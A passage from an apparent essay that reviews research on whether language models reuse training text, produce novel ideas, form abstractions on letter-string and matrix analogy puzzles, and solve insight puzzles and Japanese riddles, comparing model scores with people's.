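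*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the output of three models with their training text, all of which is public. When a model was given the opening of a training document, the longest passage its continuation shared with the training text averaged 25 to 32 tokens. The average fell to 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly ten words, when the model was given an ordinary sentence from elsewhere. At most three in 10,000 continuations of ordinary sentences were complete copies of 50 tokens or more.

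Without a prompt, the models often copied at least as much as when given the opening of a training document. Most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the training data. Researchers found the same sort of material in unprompted GPT-2 samples in 2021. The three models are fairly small and had no chat training, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial systems. But they suggest that in ordinary use a model mostly reuses phrases, and copies long passages mainly when those passages recur in its training data.

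### New wording and new ideas

A low overlap score does not by itself show insight, since nonsense such as "the marmalade prosecuted Tuesday's elbows" probably appears in no corpus. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely new wording is related to creativity. The researchers asked 26 professional writers to closely read short passages of fiction, half from the *New Yorker* and half by language models. The writers judged whether particular expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed original, and the researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria.

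Unusual word sequences raised the odds that the writers would find an expression creative. Even so, among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual sequences, about 91 per cent of the writers' judgements fell short of "creative". That partly reflects how rarely the writers found any expression original (7 per cent overall). But the measure also missed good writing made of ordinary words. One writer admired the line "Even when you're here, you're not here", which has almost no unusual sequences.

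In passages by the two open models in the main study, expressions with more unusual wording fitted their context less well, while unusual wording had no effect on fit in the human passages. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", and a reader marked the phrase as out of place. A model can raise its novelty score by choosing less likely words, but those words may not suit the scene.

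Defenders of the models can make a similar point about people, who also reuse a great deal. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any snippet found on the internet as a reproduction, and applies the same test to short stories and film reviews by people, who also write such snippets. Handel borrowed freely from other composers. In some trades reuse is desirable. A lawyer who reworded every standard clause would put her clients at risk, and a diagnosis is usually better if other doctors have made it before. I think this reply defeats the charge that reuse alone disqualifies the models, but it leaves open whether they ever have ideas of their own.

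Nuño Sempere tested this informally in *Can GPT-3 produce new ideas?* He gave three stock patterns of argument to ChatGPT and a late version of GPT-3, both post-trained, and asked for new examples. The first pattern was the saying that if you've never missed a plane, you spend too much time at the airport. The second, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, was the claim that we pretend an institution is for one thing when it mostly does another. The third was the argument that a custom which arose by historical accident is unlikely to be morally necessary.

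The saying about planes works because avoiding every missed flight is worse than missing one occasionally. ChatGPT kept this trade-off when it wrote that someone who has never overcooked a meal isn't experimenting enough in the kitchen. Its line that you aren't driving enough if you've never had a flat tyre has the same grammar but loses most of the point. "If you've never lost something, you're not misplacing things often enough" is close to a tautology. When given Hanson's pattern, both models mostly produced familiar complaints, such as that social media exists to make money.

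Sempere concluded that GPT-3 could produce somewhat original variations, but was still far from inventing new kinds of science or much better concepts. In Boden's terms, the models explored a style he had chosen and explained. His choice of patterns that people had not yet exploited much was arguably the most inventive step in the experiment. He did not compare the models with people, many of whom would also run short of good examples well before the twentieth.

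### The same answer from different models

An answer that looks original on its own may closely resemble the model's other answers and those of other models. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave each of 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and used these to score how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

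*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the scores lack a proper comparison. Answers to different requests score near zero because they have no topic in common, so any two answers to the same request will look similar beside them. Jiang and colleagues themselves caution that their reference is not a matched baseline. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, between 20 and 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains after the correction.

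The metaphor about time is a favourable example for the view that models repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics on 15 newer models, and time was among the least varied, with a river in 81 per cent of the answers. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. But much of this variety came from models that offered several metaphors, and among answers that settled on one, 85 per cent used a river. The models evidently have other metaphors available, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

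Neither team collected answers from people. If 50 people each wrote a metaphor about time, many might choose a river too. Fifty people are the right comparison for 50 runs of a model, since one person asked 50 times would remember her earlier answers and try something else, but a model starts afresh each time. Sameness still matters more in a model than in a person, because millions of people may consult the same few models, whereas a poet with one favourite image affects only her own poems.

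### Linking distant ideas

Experiments on combinatorial creativity come closer to testing ideas than counts of words do. Schapiro and colleagues gave 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra, pairs of unrelated things and asked them to find a chain of associations, draw an analogy, or blend the two into something new. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 wrote that both have a covering that hosts small creatures, barnacles on the whale and dust mites in the mattress. Because a vacuum cleaner removes the mites, the model came up with a drone that grooms whales.

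The models were 10 to 16 percentage points worse at blends than at the other two tasks, because they struggled to find an abstraction that fitted both things. One in five of their inventions reused at least two properties that another model had come up with for the same item. Still, nearly every model outscored the 75 people who did the same tasks. Few people practise connecting unrelated things like whales and mattresses, so outscoring them is weak evidence of a professional inventor's skill, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat combinations they have already seen.

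*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) used a more practical task. It asked 140 people and seven models to design a feature for an everyday product, such as a backpack. Half of the ideas had to borrow a property from a random source, such as a cactus, and the other half had to meet a user need. OpenAI's o3 rewrote all the ideas in one style before about 1,000 other people rated them, so the raters did not see the original wording. The rewriting might have favoured the models, because o3 was one of the seven, but the models ranked in the same order in a pilot study without rewriting.

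The models' ideas were more original than people's on average. A random source made people's ideas more original but gave the models no overall benefit. Only the highest-rated models improved, and only when the source was very remote from the product. Liu and colleagues had suggested that models might already reach distant ideas without help. People also tended to borrow surface features of the source, while the models borrowed its structure or function. In this respect the models resembled the experts in earlier research that Liu and colleagues describe, in which geoscientists compared a floating balloon to warm water rising through cold, while novices compared it to other things in the air.

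In both experiments, however, the researchers decided what the models should think about. Liu and colleagues begin their paper with George de Mestral, the Swiss engineer who came home from a walk in 1941, looked at the burrs in his dog's fur under a microscope, and went on to invent Velcro. Nobody had told him to compare a burr with a fastener. The ideas based on users' needs are a fairer test of this ability because the models had to find the problem themselves, and they still did better than the people. But the researchers had still asked the models to look for a problem with a backpack.

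## Whether the models form abstractions that carry over to new problems

To get from a burr to a fastener, de Mestral needed an abstraction that kept the way hooks hold things in place and left out the dog and the fur. Psychologists test this ability with analogy problems, and since 2020 researchers have argued over whether language models can still solve these problems when their superficial details change. Premise 2 depends partly on the answer, because lawyers and doctors have to apply what they learned from old cases to new ones that look different. Much of the argument has been about puzzles made only of letters.

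### Letter strings and the first trials of GPT-3

In the early 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter puzzles as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what iijjkk changes to. Most people say iijjll. They see abc as a run of consecutive letters whose last letter has moved forward by one, so they treat iijjkk as a run of pairs and move the last pair forward. Someone who took the rule to be "replace the third letter with d" would write iidjkk. The puzzles have no official answers, though people mostly agree on the best one.

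In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (August 2020), Melanie Mitchell gave GPT-3 letter-string analogy puzzles. As Hofstadter's student, she had written Copycat, a program that solved many of them. GPT-3 did very badly at first. Several people told her to put spaces between the letters, because the network may receive an unspaced string as one or two tokens instead of separate letters. With the spaces, GPT-3 began to get puzzles right. When others took her posts about this as proof of human-like ability, she tested GPT-3 more systematically, with five trials of each prompt.

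Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 could not solve even simple puzzles. With one example, it gave the correct answer, i j l, on all five trials. It failed on a longer string after one example and after two of different lengths, but succeeded after three. GPT-3 did worse on puzzles with groups of letters, and even after three examples it never produced r r r r s s s s u u u u, the answer people prefer. Yet it solved a puzzle that looks harder, in which the string s s t s t u contains the series s, st, stu. GPT-3 extended the string to s s t s t u v every time.

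Mitchell thought that the worked examples undermined the test, because people make analogies without first studying examples of them. GPT-3 might also have copied the pattern of the earlier answers and ignored the rest of the puzzle. Chalmers was more impressed. In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, he called GPT-3's early results in her tests remarkable for a program that nobody had tuned for these puzzles, though not as good as Copycat's.

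The models' need for examples is a weak objection when the comparison is with skilled work, since trainee doctors also study worked cases for years. The failures on longer strings are more serious, because a student who has understood the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" doesn't need to see it done at every length.

### GPT-3 against college students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with UCLA students. It used a later version, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so the model's scores can't be attributed to text prediction alone. This version solved letter-string problems without worked examples, which the version Mitchell tested could not do. Webb and colleagues found that older versions also did well in some settings, and concluded that several factors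 had contributed to GPT-3's performance.

In one task, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of shapes, with digits in place of the shapes. If the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a gap, each row goes up in twos and the missing digit is 9. Harder grids combined up to three rules. The researchers created the task themselves, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. According to UCLA's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, GPT-3 solved 80 per cent of the problems, while the 40 students averaged just below 60 per cent and the best student solved them all.

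On letter-string puzzles, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students. If a student had a 50 per cent chance of being right, GPT-3 would have about a 64 per cent chance. Both scored lower as the researchers added twists, such as reversing the string or doubling its letters. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the kinds of puzzle that students found harder, with a correlation of 0.70 between their scores. It could even apply the idea of "the next one along" to temperatures, when asked what "cold cool warm" becomes if abc becomes abd.

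The students did better than GPT-3 at matching stories. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk sees that he wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then picks which of two stories about a country that makes clever computers matches it. In the right one, a neighbour attacks and fails, the country sells it computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In the wrong one, the country sells the computers first, hoping for peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway, using the computers to guide its missiles. Both share most of their events with the hawk story, but only the right one has the same causes. GPT-3's odds of choosing correctly were about 0.37 times the students', and when the story changed the characters as well as the setting, its choices were not reliably better than chance. GPT-4 did better in a preliminary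 test.

Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to use an analogy to solve a problem. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also damage healthy tissue. Aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions would work, but people seldom think of this unprompted. GPT-3 didn't either, and suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. When it first read a story about a general who splits his army and sends small groups along separate roads to a fortress, it gave the right answer and explained which parts of the stories matched. With two irrelevant stories added, it failed until the researchers prompted it to consider the earlier stories. People respond to distractions and hints in the same way. Both the problem and the story are well known to psychologists and may have been in GPT-3's training text, but simple recall doesn't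 explain why GPT-3 solved the problem only after reading the story.

GPT-3 mostly failed a similar test, which asked how to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach. It could say which parts of a helpful story corresponded to which parts of the problem, but most of its solutions made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attribute this to poor physical reasoning rather than poor analogies. They also point out that GPT-3 learned nothing lasting from the story about the general. It went back to its old answer once the story was removed from the prompt, whereas a doctor who had understood the solution would remember it for her next patient.

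### Altered alphabets

The ordinary alphabet appears very often in GPT-3's training text, so a model might solve letter-string problems because it knows the alphabet rather than because it grasps a rule. In *Response*, a commentary on the UCLA results, Hodel and West (2023) argued that the tests could not establish a general ability to reason about new problems. They tried shuffled alphabets and larger steps between letters. According to a later account in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one of these types of change.

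An altered puzzle comes with its own alphabet, which the solver can consult:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

One puzzle uses a reordered alphabet in which b, f, z, t, n are consecutive letters, and so are p, d, i, c, s. If b f z t changes to b f z n, the last letter has moved on by one, so p d i c should change to p d i s. This is the same rule that turns abc into abd, applied to a new letter order. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

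Lewis and Mitchell gave puzzles like this to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers moved between two and twenty letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On puzzles with no further twist, people got 75 per cent right across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 45 for GPT-4 and 35 for GPT-3.5. People's scores stayed fairly steady as the alphabets changed, while the models' scores fell, especially on symbols. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles because everyone did badly. On puzzles with three twists, people scored 26 per cent and GPT-4 just under 20.

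When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 for the letter after a given one in the new alphabets, it was right every time, even where letters had moved. The models' errors were therefore not simply due to misreading the alphabets. GPT-4 had the information needed to solve the puzzle but often failed to use it.

They also changed the number grids. One version moved the gap away from the bottom right corner, and another replaced the digits with symbols. A separate group of 301 people took part.

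| Version of the grid | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gap in the last cell | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digits, gap anywhere | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Symbols, gap in the last cell | 70% | 79% | 79% |

The models did about as well with symbols as with digits, so they were not relying on familiar numbers. But moving the gap out of the last cell lowered their accuracy by about 33 percentage points and did not lower people's. When the gap is in the last cell, the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what models are trained to produce. When it is anywhere else, the model must also use what comes after the gap. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap in all nine positions of a sample grid, so its errors did not come from failing to find it.

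On story problems, GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the order of the answers. It chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order, so GPT-4's advantage over them when the right answer came first could have come partly from a preference for the first option. Rewording the right answer so that it no longer matched the original story sentence by sentence lowered GPT-4's score from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70. With so few stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether the rewording had really affected GPT-4 more than people.

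Relying on familiar arrangements doesn't by itself make a model unlike an expert, since chess masters also lose their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. But the people in these experiments were not experts in letter strings, and they still handled an unfamiliar alphabet on their first attempt. Judged by how well they carry over to unfamiliar problems, people's abstractions were better than the models'.

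### Whether the failures come from counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier report by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models are known to count badly. Researchers who test young children take care that a child doesn't fail a reasoning task for an unrelated reason, such as not following the instructions, and Webb and colleagues wanted models to be tested with the same care.

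Webb and colleagues tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. For the puzzle above, a program can number the letters, so that b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9 and b f z n becomes 6 7 8 10. The letters p d i c become 21 22 23 24. Adding one to the last number gives 25, and the 25th letter is s. GPT-4 wrote such programs without being told to. It did significantly worse than people without code, but its scores were not significantly different from theirs when it could use code. The researchers got nearly identical results with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 had not memorised the published puzzles.

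Using code closed GPT-4's gap with people, but the model still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong, according to Webb and colleagues' tables of errors. It missed all 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. It also missed nine of the ten that required extending a sequence by a double step, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle.

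Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46 per cent) followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 39 per cent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Such answers show some abstraction, though usually less than the intended rule requires.

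Webb and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without code, but they told the version without code to give only its answer. The version with code could reason at length, and usually did. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from writing out the steps, which helps models on many tasks, rather than from being able to count. A fairer test would have let both versions write out their reasoning.

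In their later paper, Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that these puzzles require counting. A solver can see that t is followed by n without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They add that Hofstadter designed the puzzles to study general analogy and did not intend them to involve arithmetic. Their check on neighbouring letters supports their claim about counting, because a model that can name the letter after c has the information it needs to solve p d i c. Counting is a better explanation for puzzles with double steps, but it does not explain the grids with a moved gap, which Webb and colleagues' reply did not cover.

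Webb and colleagues have nevertheless shown that GPT-4 could often state the right rule and apply it in an alphabet it was very unlikely to have seen, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised solutions. Lewis and Mitchell have shown that when the models had to answer at once, they often failed to apply such rules in conditions where people succeeded. Professionals rarely have to answer at once, so the result with code may be more relevant to a model that can take its time drafting a brief. But GPT-4 sometimes did not use the code when it needed to, which is less reassuring because a professional has to know when to check.

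All of these scores come from models that are now old. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell for its account of letter strings, and they tested no reasoning models. Today's reasoning models write out their steps by default, so they would probably do better on altered alphabets. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggest this. But a high score on those games would not show whether moving a gap still affects performance.

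### Rules for languages that do not exist

A critic could say that the model solves problems with an altered alphabet by combining familiar pieces, since an altered alphabet is still an alphabet. The same problem arose with Roish, the language Askell invented in 2020. She asked whether generalising differs in any meaningful way from combining, but her example could not settle the question, because relying on familiar patterns and grasping the rule would both have led to the right output.

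An experimenter can test whether a model is applying a rule or repeating familiar patterns by choosing a rule that those patterns would break. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). (Julia Witte Zimmerman is not the Annette Zimmermann who edited the 2020 symposium.) They described in ordinary English fictional languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and gave the models no examples of the output. They were testing a strong version of the parrot claim, in which everything a model does comes from surface regularities, such as which words tend to occur together. If that claim is true, the models should drift back towards ordinary language, since almost nothing in their training text looks like the right answer.

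The tasks were of three kinds.

- **Exposure and use.** The researchers compared what a model wrote when its prompt merely contained a rule with what it wrote when the prompt told it to follow the rule. Words in the prompt affect a model's output either way, so any difference has to come from the instruction.
- **Unrelated meanings.** Related words usually occur near one another, and here the rule worked against this tendency.
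- **Translation.** A model had to express the same relations in a radically different form, and the researchers compared its output with an answer key.

Zimmerman and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Qwen with and without written reasoning, OLMo and Llama 50 times each on every rule. For most rules, they also varied the prompt's wording to check that success didn't depend on a particular phrasing. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. These are the most convincing results, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a whole translation in a strange language by accident, while a general shift toward the right answer could have many causes.

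Performance varied widely between models, and one of the two translation rules was harder than the other. Llama is the most relevant model for the comparison with GPT-3 because the researchers chose it as a base model, one without post-training. It moved towards the rules less than the other models did, so the evidence that text prediction alone is enough is weaker than the evidence about language models in general. This first report also covers only some of the researchers' 14 rules, and they did not choose the models to show the effects of size or training.

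They claim only that this kind of abstraction exists in the models, not that the models understand as people do. A few clear successes are enough to support that claim. A defender of premise 2 needs consistent success, because a lawyer who applied a new statute on some days and the old law on others would lose her clients. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that familiar patterns still strongly constrain what the models write. Slipping from p d i s to p d i d would be a small example of this.

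On Askell's question, they partly agree with her. They write that if patterns can be as abstract as we like, everything in their experiment is pattern matching, and no sharp line separates surface regularities from meaning. But they reject the idea that the patterns are all near the surface. On this account, combining and generalising differ in degree. A model that reuses the phrase "the tenant shall pay" is combining words, while one that applies the idea of an obligation to a language with no word for "shall" is combining ideas general enough to fit new cases. Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that the model understands, because they define meaning by a speaker's intent.

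### Abstract rules inside the network

Right answers don't reveal how a model reached them. In an experiment with everyday stories, Studdiford and Lupyan found attention heads that respond to changes in relation and others that respond to changes in detail. But researchers need to show what such heads do with a rule once the network has picked it up to support a claim about abstraction.

In their first paper, Webb and colleagues suggested two reasons a network like GPT-3 might be suited to analogies. First, attention gives more weight to tokens whose lists of numbers match, much as psychologists' models of analogy match similar parts of two situations. Second, attention uses one set of numbers to determine which tokens get weight and another to determine what information is taken from them. This resembles a form letter, in which "the tenant" marks a place that any name can fill. A system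 that can handle the place separately from the name has the beginnings of an abstract rule. But they did not know whether GPT-3 worked this way, and they also considered that its scale might let it solve a puzzle all at once, where a person would break it into parts.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) offers more direct evidence, from Qwen 3-4B and a model in Google's Gemma family. The researchers began with identity rules such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. "Cat pen cat" and "red six red" both follow this rule, although they have no words in common. The study describes a three-stage circuit, meaning a set of attention heads that work together. Heads in the first stage represent each item by its role, as an A or a B. Heads in the second predict which role comes next. Heads in the third retrieve the item that fills that role, and only this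 stage depends on which words A and B stand for.

The researchers found these heads much as Studdiford and Lupyan had, by copying one head's output between runs on two slightly different prompts. They later applied this method to letter strings. To locate the first two stages, they paired prompts that began with the same letters but followed different rules, one moving the last letter forward and the other moving the first letter back. If copying a head's output pushes the answer towards the other rule, that head carries information about the rule, not just the letters. For the retrieval stage, they kept the rule the same and changed the letters.

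The same three stages appeared. One head was the most important in the second stage for both kinds of task, and another was the most important in the third, however many worked examples the prompt contained. The first stage used different heads for letter strings and identity rules, which makes some sense because detecting that two items are the same differs from detecting that one follows another in the alphabet. Once the relation has been detected, the later stages seem to reuse some of the same components. This is the best evidence here that a model has something general enough to carry over to new problems, though the overlap was only partial and both tasks used very short sequences.

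The circuit didn't guarantee a right answer. With two worked examples, both models largely solved the puzzles that moved a letter forward, but had more trouble moving one back. Gemma had learned what form the answer should take, and copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time, but it got the letter it had to change right in only 23.6 per cent of cases. This may be partly because the alphabet runs forwards in nearly all writing. People also find it harder to recite backwards.

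The study's title refers to a latent circuit that examples amplify. This bears on whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it already knows, which Brown and colleagues left open. For these simple rules, the examples seem to strengthen a circuit that training has already built. That would also explain why GPT-3 in Mitchell's tests failed without examples and succeeded with one, although nobody has traced this circuit in GPT-3 itself.

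Copying a head's output shows that the head affects an answer, but other parts of the network may also support or oppose that answer. Because a model has heads for details as well as for relations, it can represent an abstract rule and still give the answer that the familiar details suggest. We also can't infer how a model compares two contracts from a circuit for three-letter strings. Researchers would have to find heads that respond to the same legal relation in a lease and a software licence, and check that changing those heads' output changes the model's advice.

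## How the models do on problems that need insight

A model that has learned an abstract rule may still fail to apply it where it fits, and some puzzles make this more likely by suggesting the wrong rule. In a classic example, a prisoner in a tower finds a rope half as long as he needs. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he splits the rope lengthwise into two thinner ropes, but most people picture him cutting it across, which would not make it any longer. Psychologists use puzzles like this one to study insight in their narrow sense of restructuring a problem, because the puzzles take little knowledge and no calculation.

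### How psychologists study insight

*Intuition and Insight* describes Stellan Ohlsson's theory of representational change, in which a solver's earlier knowledge can impose constraints that the problem never stated, such as that halving a rope means halving its length. Attempts within those constraints keep failing until the solver reaches an impasse. Restructuring removes a constraint, and the answer soon follows. This is a difficulty for premise 1, because here the learned pattern is the obstacle. It also suggests that a program trained on ordinary text might do badly, since people who halve a rope nearly always cut it across.

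Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can tell when they are close to a solution. Students worked on insight puzzles and on algebra problems from a school textbook, for up to four minutes each. Every 15 seconds they marked a line from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer. On algebra problems, the marks moved gradually towards "hot" during the last minute. On insight puzzles, they moved little until the student had the answer.

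The difference was only a tendency. Of the 73 students, 39 gave usable ratings. When one of them had solved both an algebra problem and an insight puzzle, the ratings rose faster for the algebra problem about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The students also overestimated how many problems they would solve. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles and solved 34 per cent, and they expected to solve 73 per cent of the algebra problems and solved 55 per cent. They could predict to some extent which algebra problems they would solve, but their predictions for the insight puzzles were hardly better than chance. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, a steady rise in warmth was more typical of wrong answers than of right ones.

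Metcalfe and Wiebe had no firm rule for choosing insight puzzles, and mostly used ones that other researchers had called insight puzzles. They proposed defining them by warmth ratings instead, so that a problem needs insight, for a particular person, if that person's warmth jumps at the end. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* supports tying the jump to the solver, since warmth rose more abruptly for riddles that people solved with an "aha" experience than for those they solved without one. By this definition, a puzzle can require insight from a beginner but not from an expert. The definition doesn't help with language models, because nobody has reason to trust a model's report of how warm it feels.

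Other supposed signs of insight are also in doubt. *The irreconcilability of insight* describes recent evidence that a full impasse comes before insight less often than psychologists had thought. *Real World Problem-Solving* reports that insight and the "aha" moment can each occur without the other. The remaining sign is restructuring, which nobody can observe directly.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon argued in 1990 that insight needs no special process. In one of their puzzles, a chessboard is missing two opposite corners, and the solver must say whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. People try arrangement after arrangement and fail. Those who solve it notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners had the same colour, so no arrangement can work. Kaplan and Simon described this as two ordinary searches, one among arrangements and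 one among ways of representing the board. Beskin and Dietrich objected that no evidence could refute this account. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* compared Ohlsson's theory with a rival that also relies on search, and found some support for both but more for Ohlsson's. If Kaplan and Simon were right, the psychologists' sense of "insight" does not rule out computer programs, since programs can search.

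### From bed, bank and mouth to river

In the Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick described in 1962, the solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that links them. For bed, bank and mouth, the answer is river, because a river has all three. Someone who thinks of furniture, a place to keep money and part of a face will probably miss this, because the answer depends on a less familiar meaning of each word.

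A patient solver could also find the answer without restructuring the problem, by listing words that go with each clue. Bed goes with flower, feather and river, bank with blood, piggy and river, and mouth with cave, loud and river. Only "river" is on all three lists. This is the kind of search Kaplan and Simon had in mind, and a text predictor is well suited to it because its training text contains many mentions of river beds and river banks. The right answer therefore doesn't show whether the solver restructured the problem. Pictures make the search harder, because a photograph of a bed with pillows strongly suggests furniture.

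In *CREATE*, Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026) built 155 picture puzzles of this kind and tried 80 of them on 25 people. Each person attempted 16 puzzles, with up to three guesses at each, and on average solved 22.8 per cent. The researchers also tested 11 models, using three versions of the task: one with only a brief request for the shared concept, one with an explanation that each picture stood for a word with a second meaning, and one with the words themselves in place of the pictures. The table gives the results for three of the models.

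| Model | Pictures, brief request | Pictures, with explanation | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.5% | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 23.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.5% | 5.0% | 56.3% |

With the brief request, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the people. But this comparison may be unfair to the models. After each puzzle, the participants answered questions about how the picture led to the word and the word to the answer, so they soon knew how the puzzles worked. The explanation gave the models similar information, and Claude then solved more than twice as many puzzles as the average person. People solved only 16.5 per cent of the puzzles on their first guess.

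But the average person set a low standard. Four participants solved nothing, while five produced nearly half of all the right answers. The best participant solved 12 of the 16 puzzles (75 per cent), well above Claude's best score with pictures, although 16 puzzles are too few to measure one person's ability precisely. People who are good at such puzzles are a better comparison for skilled work. Some failures may also have come from missing vocabulary, since one puzzle required knowing that driver, shell and pipe are all operating-system terms.

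There is no human score to compare with the 90 per cent from words, because nobody gave the participants that version. It is also a different test, because the printed word "bank" can have either meaning, while the picture shows only the wrong one. Giving the words therefore removes much of the need for restructuring and leaves a search for associations, which the models do very well.

Nearly 23 per cent of the models' wrong answers described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 9 per cent of people's wrong guesses. Given pictures of a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, which are all names of cocktails, Claude answered "Things that are green". In the 146 runs where a model correctly named all three hidden words from the pictures, it found the link only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the models were given the same words as text. The pictures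 seem to have kept the models on the literal meaning even after they had written down the word that should have suggested another. This resembles the fixation that Ohlsson describes in people, except that people gave up on 37.5 per cent of the puzzles, whereas the models always produced an answer.

People and models also found different puzzles hard. All five people who saw the river puzzle solved it, but Claude was the only model that did. None of the five people who saw a hook, a cross and a jab thought of boxing, but Claude did. The models are unlikely to have memorised these puzzles, because Yang and colleagues assembled them for the study, with help from a Gemini model that they did not test.

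### Riddles, and right answers that models drop

Japanese children's riddles, called *nazonazo*, usually depend on hearing or reading a word in a second way. One that many children know asks which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. Others depend on taking a written character apart or reading numbers as syllables. For *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues collected 201 such riddles from a public website and gave 120 of them to 126 people, who answered 20 each. They also tested 38 models, which had one attempt at each riddle and could not search the web.

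People solved 52.9 per cent of the problems on average, reasoning models 17.6 per cent and other models 7.6 per cent. GPT-5, the newest model tested and by far the best, scored within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human average (46.6 to 59.2 per cent). Mizumoto and colleagues rightly caution that this does not establish that GPT-5 and people are equally good. Newer models tended to do better, but larger ones did not. The study included no models from 2026, so its group averages are a poor guide to current systems.

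Language may account for part of the gap. A model receives Japanese text as tokens, which do not directly convey the sound of a pun or the strokes of a character, much as GPT-3 did not receive the separate letters in Mitchell's unspaced puzzles. A model that misses a pun for this reason has failed at spelling or sound before insight is needed. The language a model reasoned in had no consistent effect. Grok 4 was right on 49 per cent of the riddles it worked through in English and 29 per cent of those in Japanese, but two other models that used both languages showed no reliable difference. Grok's language may also have depended on the riddle.

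The website put each answer one click away from its riddle, so both could have been in the models' training data. The low scores suggest that most of the models had not memorised the answers, though this reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-5. People's scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. Mizumoto and colleagues think this is consistent with the sudden way people solve insight problems, but some of those with full marks may instead have known the riddles since childhood. If so, the average human score of 52.9 per cent overstates how well people solve riddles that are new to them.

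Mizumoto and colleagues also read what four models wrote before answering. Sometimes a model wrote the right answer, continued searching, and then gave a wrong one.

| Model | Wrong answers | Right answer had appeared in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 (39%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 48 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 (25%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 172 | 9 (5%) |

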